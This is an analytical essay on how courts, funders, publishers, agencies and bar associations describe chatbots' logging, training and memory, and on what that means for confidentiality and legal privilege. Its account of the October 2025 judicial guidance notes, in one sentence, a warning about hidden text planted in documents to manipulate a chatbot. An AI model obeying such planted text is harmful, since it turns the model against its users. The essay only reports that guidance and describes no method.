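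It's hard to find an institution that took up the correction. Samsung's reported worries resemble the NCSC's list, but nothing in the reports suggests that Samsung had read it. The American science funders that made rules later in 2023 didn't mention it in their announcements. In December 2023, guidance for judges in England and Wales still warned that chatbots remember every question.

One reason may be that the correction hardly changed the advice. David C and Paul J advised people to keep sensitive information out of public chatbots and to avoid queries that would cause trouble if they became public. Somebody who believed that ChatGPT repeated everything users told it would give the same advice. The two accounts lead to different rules only when an organisation considers alternatives to public chatbots. The NCSC post discusses models that a company rents privately from a cloud provider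 or runs itself, and lists questions to ask the provider, such as when its employees can view prompts. These questions would seem irrelevant to someone who thinks that every model learns from whatever it is given.

### Confidential grant proposals

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relies on volunteer scientists to judge grant proposals in confidence. Science reported in July 2023 that the neuroscientist Greg Siegle had heard a colleague at a conference that April enthuse about using ChatGPT to draft these reviews. A reviewer could paste in a proposal's abstract, aims and research strategy and ask for an assessment. Siegle and colleagues wrote to the NIH that allowing this would set "a dangerous precedent".

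On 23 June 2023, NIH banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) justifies the ban on the grounds that nobody can guarantee where AI tools send and store data, or how anyone might later use it. Reviewers must sign a confidentiality agreement that includes the ban, though NIH may make exceptions for technology needed for accessibility.

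The NIH Center for Scientific Review's *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality* illustrates the rule with two invented reviewers. Dr. Smith pastes parts of some proposals into a popular public chatbot to get a first draft of the reviews. Dr. Hal uses a specialised platform trained on biomedical papers and NIH-funded grants. NIH forbids both. It can dismiss a reviewer who does this, refer them for government-wide suspension or debarment, or pursue a civil or criminal case if the breach is serious enough.

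The reasoning in the NIH notice depends on logging and on uncertainty about later training, so it holds even if the model learns nothing. A reviewer who emailed a proposal to a stranger would breach confidentiality even if the stranger deleted it unread, and pasting it into ChatGPT is a breach for the same reason.

Science reported as fact what NIH had left uncertain. Its article states that when someone feeds part of a proposal into an online AI tool, "the information becomes part of its training data". In July 2023 that was possible but far from certain, partly because ChatGPT users could already opt out of training.

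NIH officials then defended the ban with a weaker argument than the one in their notice. Jared Roach of the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle had objected that reviewers also reveal confidential ideas when they search Google. If a proposal claimed that cayenne pepper cures Alzheimer's disease, he said, many reviewers would search for that claim, and "every query you make to Google goes into a database". The officials replied that web searches are different because they "don't use inputs for potential fodder for future outputs", according to Times Higher Education's *NIH ban on AI in grant review ‘lacks technological understanding’* (2023).

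This justifies the ban by the possibility that submitted text will later be used in training and shown to others, which is a weaker basis than the logging of that text. The distinction between search and generative AI is also doubtful, because Google's autocomplete suggestions partly reflect what other people have typed. Mohammad Hosseini, a researcher at Northwestern University who supported the ban, gave a better reason for treating the two differently, which would hold even if neither company trained on user input. A search usually contains a few words, whereas a reviewer who wants a critique is likely to enter the entire proposal.

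NIH's ban is harder to justify for a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer because, as several scientists pointed out on NIH's blog, it doesn't send the proposal anywhere. NIH replied that it expected to provide more guidance in a "rapidly evolving area", but a reminder from NIH (2026), published in May, still lists the prohibition without distinguishing between types of AI. A corrected account of how deployed models learn would leave the ban on public chatbots in place, but wouldn't justify extending it to a model that works offline.

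NIH needs its other argument to defend the wider ban, which is that it picks reviewers for their own expertise and opinions. The officials added that AI draws on what people have already published, so originality is "lost and homogenized". Lin calls the general version of this claim, that language models regress to the mean, another misconception, because bland answers usually reflect how a company has set up its product. But NIH doesn't need the claim, because it can simply want a particular scientist's judgement, much as a teacher can ban calculators from an arithmetic test without claiming that they give wrong answers.

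The US National Science Foundation (NSF) wrote a rule that fits the confidentiality argument more closely. In December 2023, NSF's *Notice to Research Community* prohibited reviewers from uploading proposals to "non-approved" tools but let them share public information with any chatbot. NSF also maintains AI systems that reviewers may use for specific purposes, according to the American Institute of Physics. The rule therefore depends on where the text goes, and NSF can approve a tool if it is satisfied with the destination.

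NSF's explanation is less precise than its rule. It says that anything uploaded to a tool outside its firewall is "entering the public domain", but a chat in OpenAI's logs isn't literally in the public domain. It adds that the technology may incorporate the information into its training data "for further use by other users". The word "may" makes this defensible as a description of later training, but the claim treats several steps as one, and those steps often fail, especially memorisation. The rule doesn't depend on this claim, because NSF has already given a sufficient reason for it by saying that it cannot stop an outside company from recording or sharing the proposal.

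### What publishers tell psychologists

Academic publishers have written similar rules for authors and reviewers. Lin examined the policies of Sage, the Association for Psychological Science and the American Psychological Association (APA) as they stood on 1 April 2026. The APA warns that the organisation running the AI "will likely have access to" whatever people enter. Lin classes this warning under the misconception that models remember everything about their users.

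That label seems a little unfair to the APA. Its sentence is about an organisation's access and doesn't mention a model's memory or learning. The claim depends only on logging, and "likely" allows for exceptions. It applies to ordinary consumer accounts and to many business accounts, because a provider that promises not to train on prompts may still store them for a while. It is also trivially true of a model on an author's own computer, because the author runs it.

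Lin is right, though, that the warning doesn't help someone choose a tool. A psychologist with interview transcripts to summarise needs to know which products keep the text, who can read it and whether the company may train on it. The APA could tell authors to ask these questions without withdrawing its warning.

Elsewhere in the policies, the publishers come closer to the opposite belief, that a model is limited to old information. Sage cautions that some models "might only have been trained on data up to a specific year", and the APS has a similar passage. This is correct about the weights, and it contradicts the idea that a model learns from each conversation. Lin objects to the publishers' inference that a model's coverage of a topic will be incomplete, because many products can now search for recent work without any change to the weights.

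Better wording might not change much in practice. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had an AI policy, usually requiring authors to disclose AI use. Authors rarely did so, and AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without. The analysis didn't measure how often reviewers or authors put confidential text into chatbots. Rules about that may work better, but there is no particular reason to expect them to.

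### Contracting documents at CISA

In January 2026 a similar lapse came to light at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects the US government's civilian networks. Politico reported that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents contained no classified information but were marked "for official use only". CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, blocked ChatGPT for most employees because it feared that sensitive information could be stored or reused outside federal systems. Gottumukkala had asked for an exception soon after arriving in May 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026).

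Officials told Politico that the uploads had set off several automated security alerts in the first week of August, and that senior officials at the department had then reviewed the possible damage. CISA's spokesperson, Marci McCarthy, disputed the dates, saying that Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, with permission and "with DHS controls in place". The public reports don't explain what those controls were or whether they included turning off training, and the review's conclusions remained unclear. By November 2026 CISA had a different acting director, Nick Andersen, as Starks (2026) reported in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*.

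The Department of Homeland Security's block is based on the logging of prompts and their later use in training, so correcting the folk theory of how deployed models learn wouldn't require changing it. The department's approved alternative, an internal chatbot called DHSChat, keeps employees' prompts inside federal networks. The alerts were meant to catch government files leaving the network, so they didn't depend on a theory of learning either.

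Journalists also had to explain why uploading the files mattered, and their explanations differed. Politico wrote that material uploaded to the public version goes to OpenAI and can be used to help answer other users' prompts. The first claim is correct. The second is true in the weak sense that training on many people's chats can make everyone's answers a little better. Training on a document that someone uploaded once is very unlikely to give any of its contents to a stranger who asks about CISA's contracts, though most readers would probably take the second claim to mean that it might.

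TechRepublic's version was that uploads "may be used to help improve responses for other users", which is easier to defend and closer to how OpenAI describes training. But TechRepublic then cited ChatGPT's more than 800 million users as a reason to worry about "how quickly sensitive material could be disseminated". The number of users doesn't affect the speed. More users would make it more likely that somebody eventually typed the right prompt, but only after OpenAI had released a model that contained the text.

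TechCrunch's *Trump's acting cybersecurity chief uploaded sensitive government docs to ChatGPT* went furthest, describing such an upload as a problem because "it allows the model to train itself on that information". SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT* then relayed TechCrunch's report to security professionals. TechCrunch's wording leaves out OpenAI, much as Senator Murphy did when he wrote that ChatGPT taught itself chemistry. This is the most damaging of the three versions for policy. A government department can negotiate with a company about training, or buy a product with different terms, but neither would help against a model that trained itself on whatever it received.

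In a letter of 5 February, Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, put eight questions to Gottumukkala and gave him two weeks to answer (Grassley, 2026). He asked why Gottumukkala had wanted the public version of ChatGPT and what limits CISA had set on its use, and requested copies of every uploaded document and of the internal review. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about "removing the documents from their platform". He did not assume in any of his questions that ChatGPT had learned anything.

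Asking about removal made sense, because a company can delete files from its logs. But the preservation order in The New York Times' lawsuit was in force when Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT, in July or August 2025, and in February 2026 OpenAI still had to keep most of the chats it had set aside under the order. If the order covered the account containing the files, OpenAI might have had to refuse a request from CISA to erase them.

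## The English courts' warning that chatbots remember every question

An employer can ban ChatGPT for a bad reason and still end up with a good rule. Bad reasoning is more likely to do harm in court, because whether a document is still confidential can determine whether the opposing side gets to read it. Since 2023, judges in England and Wales have had an official description of what chatbots do with people's questions, and its most alarming claim is wrong.

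### One warning in three editions

On 12 December 2023, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its first advice on AI for judges, their clerks and other staff, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*. The guidance says public chatbots "remember every question that you ask them" and anything else people enter. That information "is then available to be used to respond to queries from other ...", and so could become publicly known. The guidance advises judges to enter nothing confidential and to regard whatever they type as "being published to all the world". Nine months earlier, the National Cyber Security Centre had tried to correct the belief that chatbots learn from users' questions and share the information with others.

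The first part of the warning was roughly right if "remember" means logging, because providers stored most chats by default. If it means product memory, the warning was wrong about ChatGPT, which couldn't yet carry anything from one chat to the next. The second part makes it sound routine for a chatbot to reveal what one user typed when answering another. A judge who had typed in the name of a child from a family case could reasonably conclude that a stranger might get the name out of ChatGPT the next day. That would have required either live updating or a shared store of everybody's questions, and ChatGPT had neither. The information could still have become public, but more likely through a software fault or a break-in than through another user's question.

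The warning also fits badly with the section before it, where the judiciary correctly explained that chatbots generate text from the prompt and their training data and don't answer from "authoritative databases". If so, one person's question can affect another person's answer only by getting into the training data. But the same paragraph mentions the "documents and data" that a chatbot "holds as source information", which sounds like a database. The warning would seem natural to anyone who thinks that chatbots look up their answers, as many people in the Searchlight survey did.

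Five days before the English guidance appeared, New Zealand's courts published nearly the same warning in more cautious wording. According to the Courts of New Zealand's *Guidelines for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Tribunals* (2023), "some" chatbots "can" remember every question and "could" then use the information to answer other people. The two documents share so much wording, including the tip that American spelling may be a sign of a chatbot's work, that one probably drew on the other or both drew on a common draft. The publication dates don't show whether New Zealand's courts added the qualifications or the English courts removed them.

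The hedged version is defensible, because some chatbots can pass on what people wrote, as South Korea's Iruda reportedly did. But a judge can't tell from it how likely this is with ChatGPT, and New Zealand's courts dropped the hedge a few pages later, writing that generative AI "draws on data that has been previously inputted by users". They then said that what a chatbot retains depends on "the platform and privacy settings". This is the most useful remark in either document, because a judge can look up the platform and its settings.

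The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) issued a second edition, under the same title, on 14 April. It repeated the warning word for word but changed the advice around it. It now told judges that turning off chat history "should prevent your data from being used to train the chatbot", and that the provider would permanently delete the conversations after 30 days. A chatbot that works like this does not remember every question, so the new advice contradicted the paragraph directly above it. The judiciary dealt with this by telling judges to assume that they were disclosing the data even with history off.

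The promise about deletion soon failed too, because from mid-May until late September the preservation order in The New York Times' lawsuit prevented OpenAI from deleting such chats. A judge who relied on the guidance that summer would have been wrong about deletion, though still right about training.

The April edition also introduced Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which judges could use on their work devices. Data they entered while signed in to their judicial accounts was "secure and will not be made public". In 2023 the judiciary had told judges to treat "all AI tools" as capable of making public anything typed into them, at least until tools designed for the courts arrived. The new edition changed this to "all public AI tools". Adding "public" was the most important change in the revision, because it made the danger depend on which service a judge uses. In *Courts*, a written answer to Parliament,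 justice minister Sackman (2025) adds that the judges' version of Copilot had gone through a data protection assessment. But if chatbots remember every question and repeat it to others, it's hard to see why Copilot would be safer than ChatGPT.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary kept the warning again in a third edition, dated 8 October 2025 and published on 31 October, although it changed "Google Bard" to "Google Gemini" in the next paragraph. It also removed advice to use a paid subscription if one had it, which was an improvement because OpenAI trains by default on chats from its paid personal plans as well as its free one. The new edition added a warning about hidden text that people plant in documents to manipulate a chatbot.

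By this time the first part of the warning had coincidentally become more accurate, because since April 2025 ChatGPT had been able to draw on all of a user's past chats, though only when answering that user.

The guidance does not seem to have been updated in 2026. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, gives October 2025 as the latest update. The warning has therefore stood for almost three years. It has probably done little harm as an instruction to judges, since a judge who believes it will keep case files out of ChatGPT, which is what the judiciary wants.

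### Claude's correction

Barristers at 1 Crown Office Row, a set of London chambers, run the UK Human Rights Blog. Its post *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025), published on 3 December, summarised the October edition of the guidance and repeated the warning. Soon afterwards an AI expert wrote in to say that the warning might be inaccurate, and the blog added a postscript with a correction from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

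Claude's text called the warning "a significant technical inaccuracy". The text was right that what one person types doesn't become available to everyone else, and it sensibly kept the advice to treat anything typed into a public chatbot as published to the world. But it also claimed that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini "do not retain conversation content to train models" by default. This was wrong for personal accounts, since by then the companies behind all three trained on chats unless the user switched this off.

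Claude may have been repeating Anthropic's old policy, which had ended only two months earlier, but that can't explain the mistake about the other two companies. The correction also said that a chatbot doesn't remember earlier conversations when a user starts a new one, which was no longer true for most ChatGPT users. The table compares both descriptions with how a personal ChatGPT account worked under default settings at the time of the post.

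| Claim | Judges' guidance | Claude's correction | ChatGPT in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live updating | Suggests it without naming a mechanism | No | No |
| Product memory | Yes, of every question | No | Yes, for the same user |
| Logging | Yes, but with deletion after 30 days if history is off | Denies keeping chats for training | Yes, generally until the user deletes the chat |
| Later training | Yes, unless history is off | Not by default | Yes, unless the user opts out |
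| Surfacing | Yes, as a matter of course | No | Possible, but with no documented case through training |

The guidance is more accurate than the correction on three of the five claims: memory, logging and later training. A barrister who believed the correction might have typed a client's name into a free account and left the training setting on.

The blogger couldn't tell who was right and complained in a postscript, "I cannot check whether Claude is right without turning to another AI Chat Bot". This is too gloomy, because the companies publish their terms and reading terms is part of a barrister's job. But King and colleagues found that the terms are scattered and hard to compare, so it is understandable that somebody might give up.

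### The Upper Tribunal on ChatGPT and privilege

Legal professional privilege is the right to withhold certain evidence from an opponent and from the court. Osborne Clarke's *AI tools and privilege in the UK* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes its two forms. Legal advice privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client made to give or get legal advice. Litigation privilege protects confidential communications with third parties made mainly to get advice or information for a current or reasonably expected lawsuit. If a tenant emails a solicitor to admit being three months behind with the rent, the landlord can't demand the email. If the tenant then posts the email on Facebook, it is no longer confidential and permanently loses its protection.

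A mistake about where a chatbot sends information can therefore lead to a mistake about someone's legal rights. The Upper Tribunal's decision in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) may contain such a mistake. Lawyers call the decision *Munir*, after the applicant in one of the two immigration cases it covers. Three judges completed it on 17 November 2025, and it was published in February 2026.

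In both cases, lawyers had filed documents that cited non-existent court decisions, and the tribunal was using its power to examine their conduct. Neither case was about privilege. In the case that did not involve Munir, the judges asked a solicitor how a fictitious decision had got into an appeal. While answering, he mentioned that he had used ChatGPT to polish emails to clients and to summarise Home Office decision letters, and said he now realised that this was a data breach. Legal Futures put the admission in its headline, *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*, though the tribunal described the matter as "principally about supervision".

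In response to the admission, the judges wrote that to put such letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT", is "to place this information ...". They said this breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. "Closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot, they said, do not put information in the public domain and can summarise letters "without these risks".

The judges restated the point in stronger terms at the end of the decision. The earlier paragraph was about client letters and Home Office letters, and advised firms that had uploaded them to consult the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The closing summary covers "confidential documents" of any kind and requires referral to that office "in any event". It also leaves out Copilot, so a lawyer who reads only the summary won't learn that the tribunal approved of some AI tools.

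The judiciary's guidance had told judges that what they type into a chatbot "should be seen as" published, which is a sensible precaution, but the tribunal in *Munir* wrote that uploading "is" publication. The tribunal may not have taken this from the guidance. Whittaker points out in *AI and privilege* that the judgment doesn't refer to the guidance and that the two use different terms. The law firm Carter Camerons nevertheless treats *Munir* as the test case for the guidance's warning.

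The tribunal's remark describes ChatGPT incorrectly. The solicitor's letters went to OpenAI, which stored them and may have been entitled to train on them. Nobody could have found them with a search engine unless he had also shared the chat through a public link, and the decision doesn't mention that he did. The finding that he breached confidentiality is better supported, because it depends only on logging: he had given information about clients' affairs to an outside company, apparently without asking them. Whether the clients had also lost their privilege is a harder question, and the tribunal answered it by relying on a claim about the internet that it hadn't tested.

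### "Open-source" ChatGPT and closed Copilot

Software is open-source if its makers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone inspect, change and reuse it, so ChatGPT is not open-source. An article in the Law Gazette suggests that readers take the tribunal's "open-source AI" to mean public or consumer AI tools, which is surely what the judges meant. Taken literally, though, the tribunal's warning is nearly the opposite of good advice, because a solicitor can download an open-weight model and run it on an office computer without sending the client's letter to anyone.

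The tribunal's two examples are also ambiguous, because each name covers several services. The Law Gazette takes "Microsoft Copilot" to mean a firm's private version. Microsoft also offers Copilot to consumers, and King and colleagues counted Microsoft among the companies that train on consumers' chats by default. A solicitor who read the decision and opened the free Copilot at home would be relying on the wrong product. OpenAI, in turn, sells business versions of ChatGPT whose chats it doesn't train on by default, and the tribunal's criticism of ChatGPT appears to cover them too.

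Several law firms have read the decision as setting a better rule than the one the judges wrote. Goodwin (2026) reads it as recognising "a distinction between AI platforms that retain and utilise data" and those that don't. Constable and Norman, in *AI and waiver of legal professional privilege*, describe the tribunal as separating open-source tools from licensed ones that protect confidentiality by contract. Both distinctions are sensible, but the judges mention neither retention nor contracts when they compare ChatGPT with Copilot.

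### How far the remark has travelled

According to Osborne Clarke, Upper Tribunal decisions such as *Munir* do not bind the High Court, although judges find them highly persuasive and often follow them. The remark is also weaker than an ordinary ruling because the tribunal didn't need it to reach its decision. Nobody was trying to keep a document from an opponent, so no lawyer had a reason to argue that privilege survived, and the judges heard no evidence about what OpenAI does with uploaded documents.

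Two professional bodies nonetheless cite the tribunal's warning, according to the barrister Peter Fields in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* The Law Society cites it in its material for solicitors, and the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, cites it in new guidance on AI. Gatehouse Chambers reports that the Board issued this guidance on 18 May 2026.

Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, was more careful in a speech to the City of London Law Society on 22 April, published as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). He recalled that when the guidance first came out, public ChatGPT was unsafe for court data partly because it "would or could learn from what was entered into it". He didn't choose between the guidance's theory that it would learn and New Zealand's that it could.

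Birss had tried ChatGPT the week before. He typed that a builder had broken his window while fixing the kitchen, and asked if he could sue. ChatGPT explained negligence, contract and the small claims court, then asked for more details, much as a solicitor would with a new client. If a solicitor had given the advice, legal advice privilege would have covered the whole exchange. Extending that privilege to a chatbot would be difficult, because in 2013 the Supreme Court refused to extend it even to accountants who advise on tax law.

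Birss then quoted the tribunal's remark as a second obstacle, but he did not adopt its reasoning. He said that public AI systems "do not appear to be confidential" and that there might be "more to be said about the precise factual position", but that "on any view one cannot assume that confidentiality is preserved". This last statement is better than those in the guidance and *Munir* because it is true whatever OpenAI does with a particular chat. Constable and Norman summarise the speech less carefully, writing that privilege is unlikely to attach because public systems "are not confidential".

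Birss also found it hard to see how a lawyer could damage a client's privilege by using a secure system, since lawyers have always been free to consult textbooks.

### Contract terms or a strict rule

Fields has written the most detailed criticism of *Munir*. He begins by rejecting two arguments that lawyers might use to defend uploading. The first is that a model turns text into vectors, long lists of numbers that nobody can read, so the lawyer has disclosed nothing. Fields answers that researchers at Cornell have reconstructed names, dates and financial details from such vectors. The second is that a single document is lost among billions of others in training. Fields thinks this description of training is broadly fair but irrelevant, because the disclosure happens when the document reaches the provider.

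On Fields's account, the deciding factor is the terms on which the provider receives the document. Even with Copilot, the document leaves the firm's computers to be processed on Microsoft's servers, and the firm is protected by a contract that restricts what Microsoft may do with it. Fields concludes that the tribunal was right about Copilot "by accident", because it seems to have assumed that the information stayed on the firm's computers. He proposes that lawyers ask one question before they upload anything: does the provider reserve the right to let a human see the data, for training, safety checks or sharing? An American judge had relied on similar terms in Anthropic's privacy policy that February.

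The legal argument is persuasive, but Fields's account of the technology contains a folk theory. He writes that the original text "is not what sits in the system" and that what remains, if anything, is "geometry". Models do turn text into vectors while they work, but the provider also stores the conversation as ordinary text, which is why people can scroll back through last month's chats. OpenAI's staff would therefore not need the Cornell method to read a client's letter. The mistake doesn't weaken his conclusion, because the stored text makes the contract more important: a promise may be all that stops the provider's staff from reading the letter.

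His question also excludes more than he may intend. Some providers of business accounts reserve the right to keep or review chats in special cases, and Anthropic may train on a business customer's chat if someone gives it a thumbs-up. A firm would have to read the exceptions in its contract as well as the main promise.

Osborne Clarke makes the best case for a simpler, stricter rule. In patent law, an inventor makes an invention public by telling even one person who is free to use the information, but not by telling someone in confidence. A court could apply the same test to privilege. Typing a secret into ChatGPT would then count as disclosure to "the public" whenever OpenAI was free to use it, and the court wouldn't have to claim that the secret was on the internet. Because users can change their settings, courts might also prefer one clear rule for all open tools to examining each account.

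The blanket warning has some merit. A court that looked into each account would need to know the person's plan, their settings that day, whether they had rated an answer, and the terms at the time. Companies change those terms, as Anthropic did in 2025. A lawyer can also follow "never paste client documents into a public chatbot" without understanding these details.

The patent test still depends on the contract, because the contract determines what the provider is free to do. For a free ChatGPT account with default settings, Fields and the strict rule give the same result. They probably do so even if the user has opted out of training, because many providers still reserve the right to review chats for abuse. They differ on a business version of ChatGPT if a court takes the tribunal's example literally, and there Fields clearly has the better argument.

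A strict rule is also better suited to telling lawyers what to do than to deciding whether their clients have lost privilege. A regulator can punish a lawyer for using ChatGPT without letting the Home Office read the client's file. Privilege belongs to the client, as Birss reminded his audience, and the tribunal didn't discuss why clients who had done nothing careless should lose that protection because their solicitor uploaded their letters.

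People without lawyers could also be at a disadvantage. Birss noted that more of them now use AI to draft what they give the court, and often present their case more clearly than he would have expected. Osborne Clarke thinks litigation privilege could cover work with a closed AI system if the usual conditions are met. Someone preparing a case on a free account might not have that protection, while an opponent's law firm could do the same work on a business account and keep it private.

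No later English ruling seems to have settled the matter. Constable and Norman would be surprised if one departed from *Munir*, unless the rules of civil procedure change first. Osborne Clarke is more open to the possibility that the High Court will distinguish posting a document on the internet from giving it to a chatbot. Birss may have further influence on the question. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, described him in October as the incoming Master of the Rolls, the judge who heads the civil side of the Court of Appeal.

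## American lawyers' rules on "self-learning" tools

On 29 July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) gave American lawyers a warning like the English judges' in Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI. Most states base their rules for lawyers on the ABA's model rules, and state regulators often follow its ethics committee's interpretations, although the ABA itself can't discipline anyone. Under the model rules, a lawyer generally needs a client's informed consent to reveal information about the client's case.

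The committee singled out "self-learning" tools, which it described as learning from themselves as they gather more data. Zuva's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* quotes the committee as writing that these tools create a risk of improper disclosure "even if the tool is used exclusively by lawyers at the same firm". A lawyer might type in information about a client, which the tool later reveals to a colleague working for someone else. The colleague may not realise where the information came from, and could give it to another client or file it in court. If people outside the firm use the same tool, they might get the information directly.

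The committee reasoned that the way many of these tools work could "lead directly or indirectly" to the exposure of client information. Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* reports that a lawyer must therefore get the client's informed consent before entering any of that information. A standard sentence in the client's contract with the lawyer isn't enough. The lawyer has to explain why they want to use the tool, what kinds of information it would receive, and how others might use that information against the client. The Bar Examiner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* notes an exception for a lawyer who uses a tool to generate ideas and enters nothing about the case.

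The ABA committee cited earlier opinions from Florida and Pennsylvania. In January 2024 the Florida Bar had told lawyers to find out whether a program is "self-learning", meaning that it adds what users type to its existing parameters (weights). Taken literally, this is live updating, which mainstream chatbots don't do. The Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations had described a vaguer risk, that information from one client's case might inform the work on another's. The committee cautioned that its own conclusion depended on the tools of mid-2024 and might change with new technology.

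### One memo in five tools

Suppose one partner at a law firm advises the company behind Project Heron, and another advises one of that company's competitors. The first partner gives an AI tool a memo about the launch. The table shows how the memo could get into the firm's work for the competitor.

| Tool | What happens to the memo | How it could reach the competitor's work |
|---|---|---|
| Searches a store of documents that the whole firm shares | The tool keeps the text and inserts passages into prompts | In an answer to the second partner, the same day |
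| Model retrained on the firm's files | The memo slightly changes the weights | In an answer from the new model, if it memorised the passage |
| Chatbot with memory, on an account that an assistant uses for both partners | The product saves notes | In the assistant's next draft for the competitor |
| Personal chatbot account with training on | The provider stores the chat and may train on it | In a later public model, after several unlikely steps |
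| Fixed model on business terms, with no shared memory or documents | The provider may store the chat for a limited time | Only through a fault, a break-in or a demand for the logs |

The shared document store fits the committee's account best, although no model in it learns anything. The firm can prevent the leak by having the software search only the files that each lawyer may open. That doesn't work for the retrained model, because every lawyer's answers come from the same weights, and the firm can't restrict access to part of them. A firm that trains one model on all its clients' files creates roughly the risk that the committee described, so it is reasonable to ask the clients first.

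A fixed model used on business terms doesn't fit the "self-learning" label at all. Its provider's logs are a risk, but so are those of the firm's email provider, and lawyers don't ask each client for special permission to send an email.

"Self-learning" thus covers retrieval, product memory and later training. A cautious lawyer may also apply it to logging, since a tool has to store text before anyone can train on it. This makes the term a poor guide to buying software. If a lawyer asks whether a product is self-learning, the company selling the shared document store can truthfully say no, even though that tool is the most likely of the five to show the memo to the wrong partner. The committee's more useful instruction was to read a tool's terms and privacy policy, or consult someone who has, to find out who can see what a lawyer enters.

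California's state bar had already written a rule that doesn't depend on any theory of how these tools learn. Its guidance, which Katten quotes, forbids lawyers to enter confidential information into any tool that "lacks adequate confidentiality and security protections". A shared data store without access permissions fails that test, and so does a consumer chatbot whose provider trains on chats.

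2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* summarised the ABA's version for lawyers in Illinois the following month and predicted that the ABA would have to update it. Zuva, which sells contract-analysis software and so has an interest in the matter, called the passage on self-learning tools the opinion's "most problematic and impactful section". Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* reports that later bar opinions have warned that lawyers and clients may lose privilege by using "public AI". "Public" is also vague, but it at least draws attention to the company that receives the text.

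### Claude and a defence strategy

In February 2026 a claim about training became part of an American ruling on privilege. Prosecutors in New York had charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. Heppner had received a subpoena and learned that he was the target of the investigation. Before his arrest in November 2025, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers hadn't asked him to, but he entered some things they had told him into Claude and later shared the reports with them. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

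On 10 February, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the documents. A week later, he explained in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that the documents failed at least two of the three requirements for attorney-client privilege, and perhaps all three. First, Claude isn't a lawyer, which was enough to decide the question. Second, the exchanges weren't confidential. Third, Heppner hadn't used Claude to get legal advice, though Rakoff thought this was a closer call. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an accountant hired by a lawyer can.

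For the third ground, Rakoff noted that when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it wasn't a lawyer and recommended consulting one. This is weak evidence about Heppner's chats, because a chatbot can disclaim legal advice in one conversation and give it in another. ChatGPT, for example, gave Sir Colin Birss a competent outline of his rights against the imaginary builder.

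For his second ground, Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, citing the version that took effect on 19 February 2025. He said that, under the policy, the company collects what users type and what Claude replies, uses this data to "train" Claude, and may disclose it to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities".

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists data from users among the sources for training its models, but further down the company promises that it "will not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models" except in three cases: its systems flag a conversation for a safety review, the user reports the material (by rating an answer, for instance), or the user explicitly opts in. So under the policy that Rakoff cited, Anthropic did not train on ordinary chats by default.

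Rakoff's statement may still have been true of some of Heppner's chats. Heppner's lawyer said only that they were from 2025, and at the end of August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats, with the setting on by default. If Heppner accepted the new terms before his arrest and left the setting on, Anthropic could have trained on his later chats. The ruling doesn't establish when he wrote them or which setting he had chosen. Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant's Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool* points out that Rakoff did not address the possibility of opting out of training. This criticism is fair if the new terms applied, but under the old ones Heppner would have had to opt in.

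Law firms then repeated the claim to their clients. Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) describes the consumer version of Claude as one that "trains on user data" and doesn't mention a setting in that passage. This roughly described Anthropic's default by February 2026, but it didn't match the policy cited in the ruling.

Correcting the mistake probably wouldn't have helped Heppner. The first ground was sufficient, and the second can hold even without training, because Anthropic kept the chats and reserved a right to disclose them in disputes even without a subpoena. The policy limits this to cases "when otherwise permitted or required by law", words that Rakoff left out of his quotation, but "permitted" still gives the company wide discretion. Rakoff also cited a January ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI,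 which found that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats that they voluntarily gave the company and that it keeps in the normal course of business. That argument rests on the company keeping logs, so it would apply equally if OpenAI never trained on a chat.

### The comparison with cloud storage

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) agree that Heppner should have lost. If he had searched Google for "securities fraud defense strategies" and handed his lawyer the results, those wouldn't have been privileged either. But they argue that Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Heppner wasn't communicating with a lawyer.

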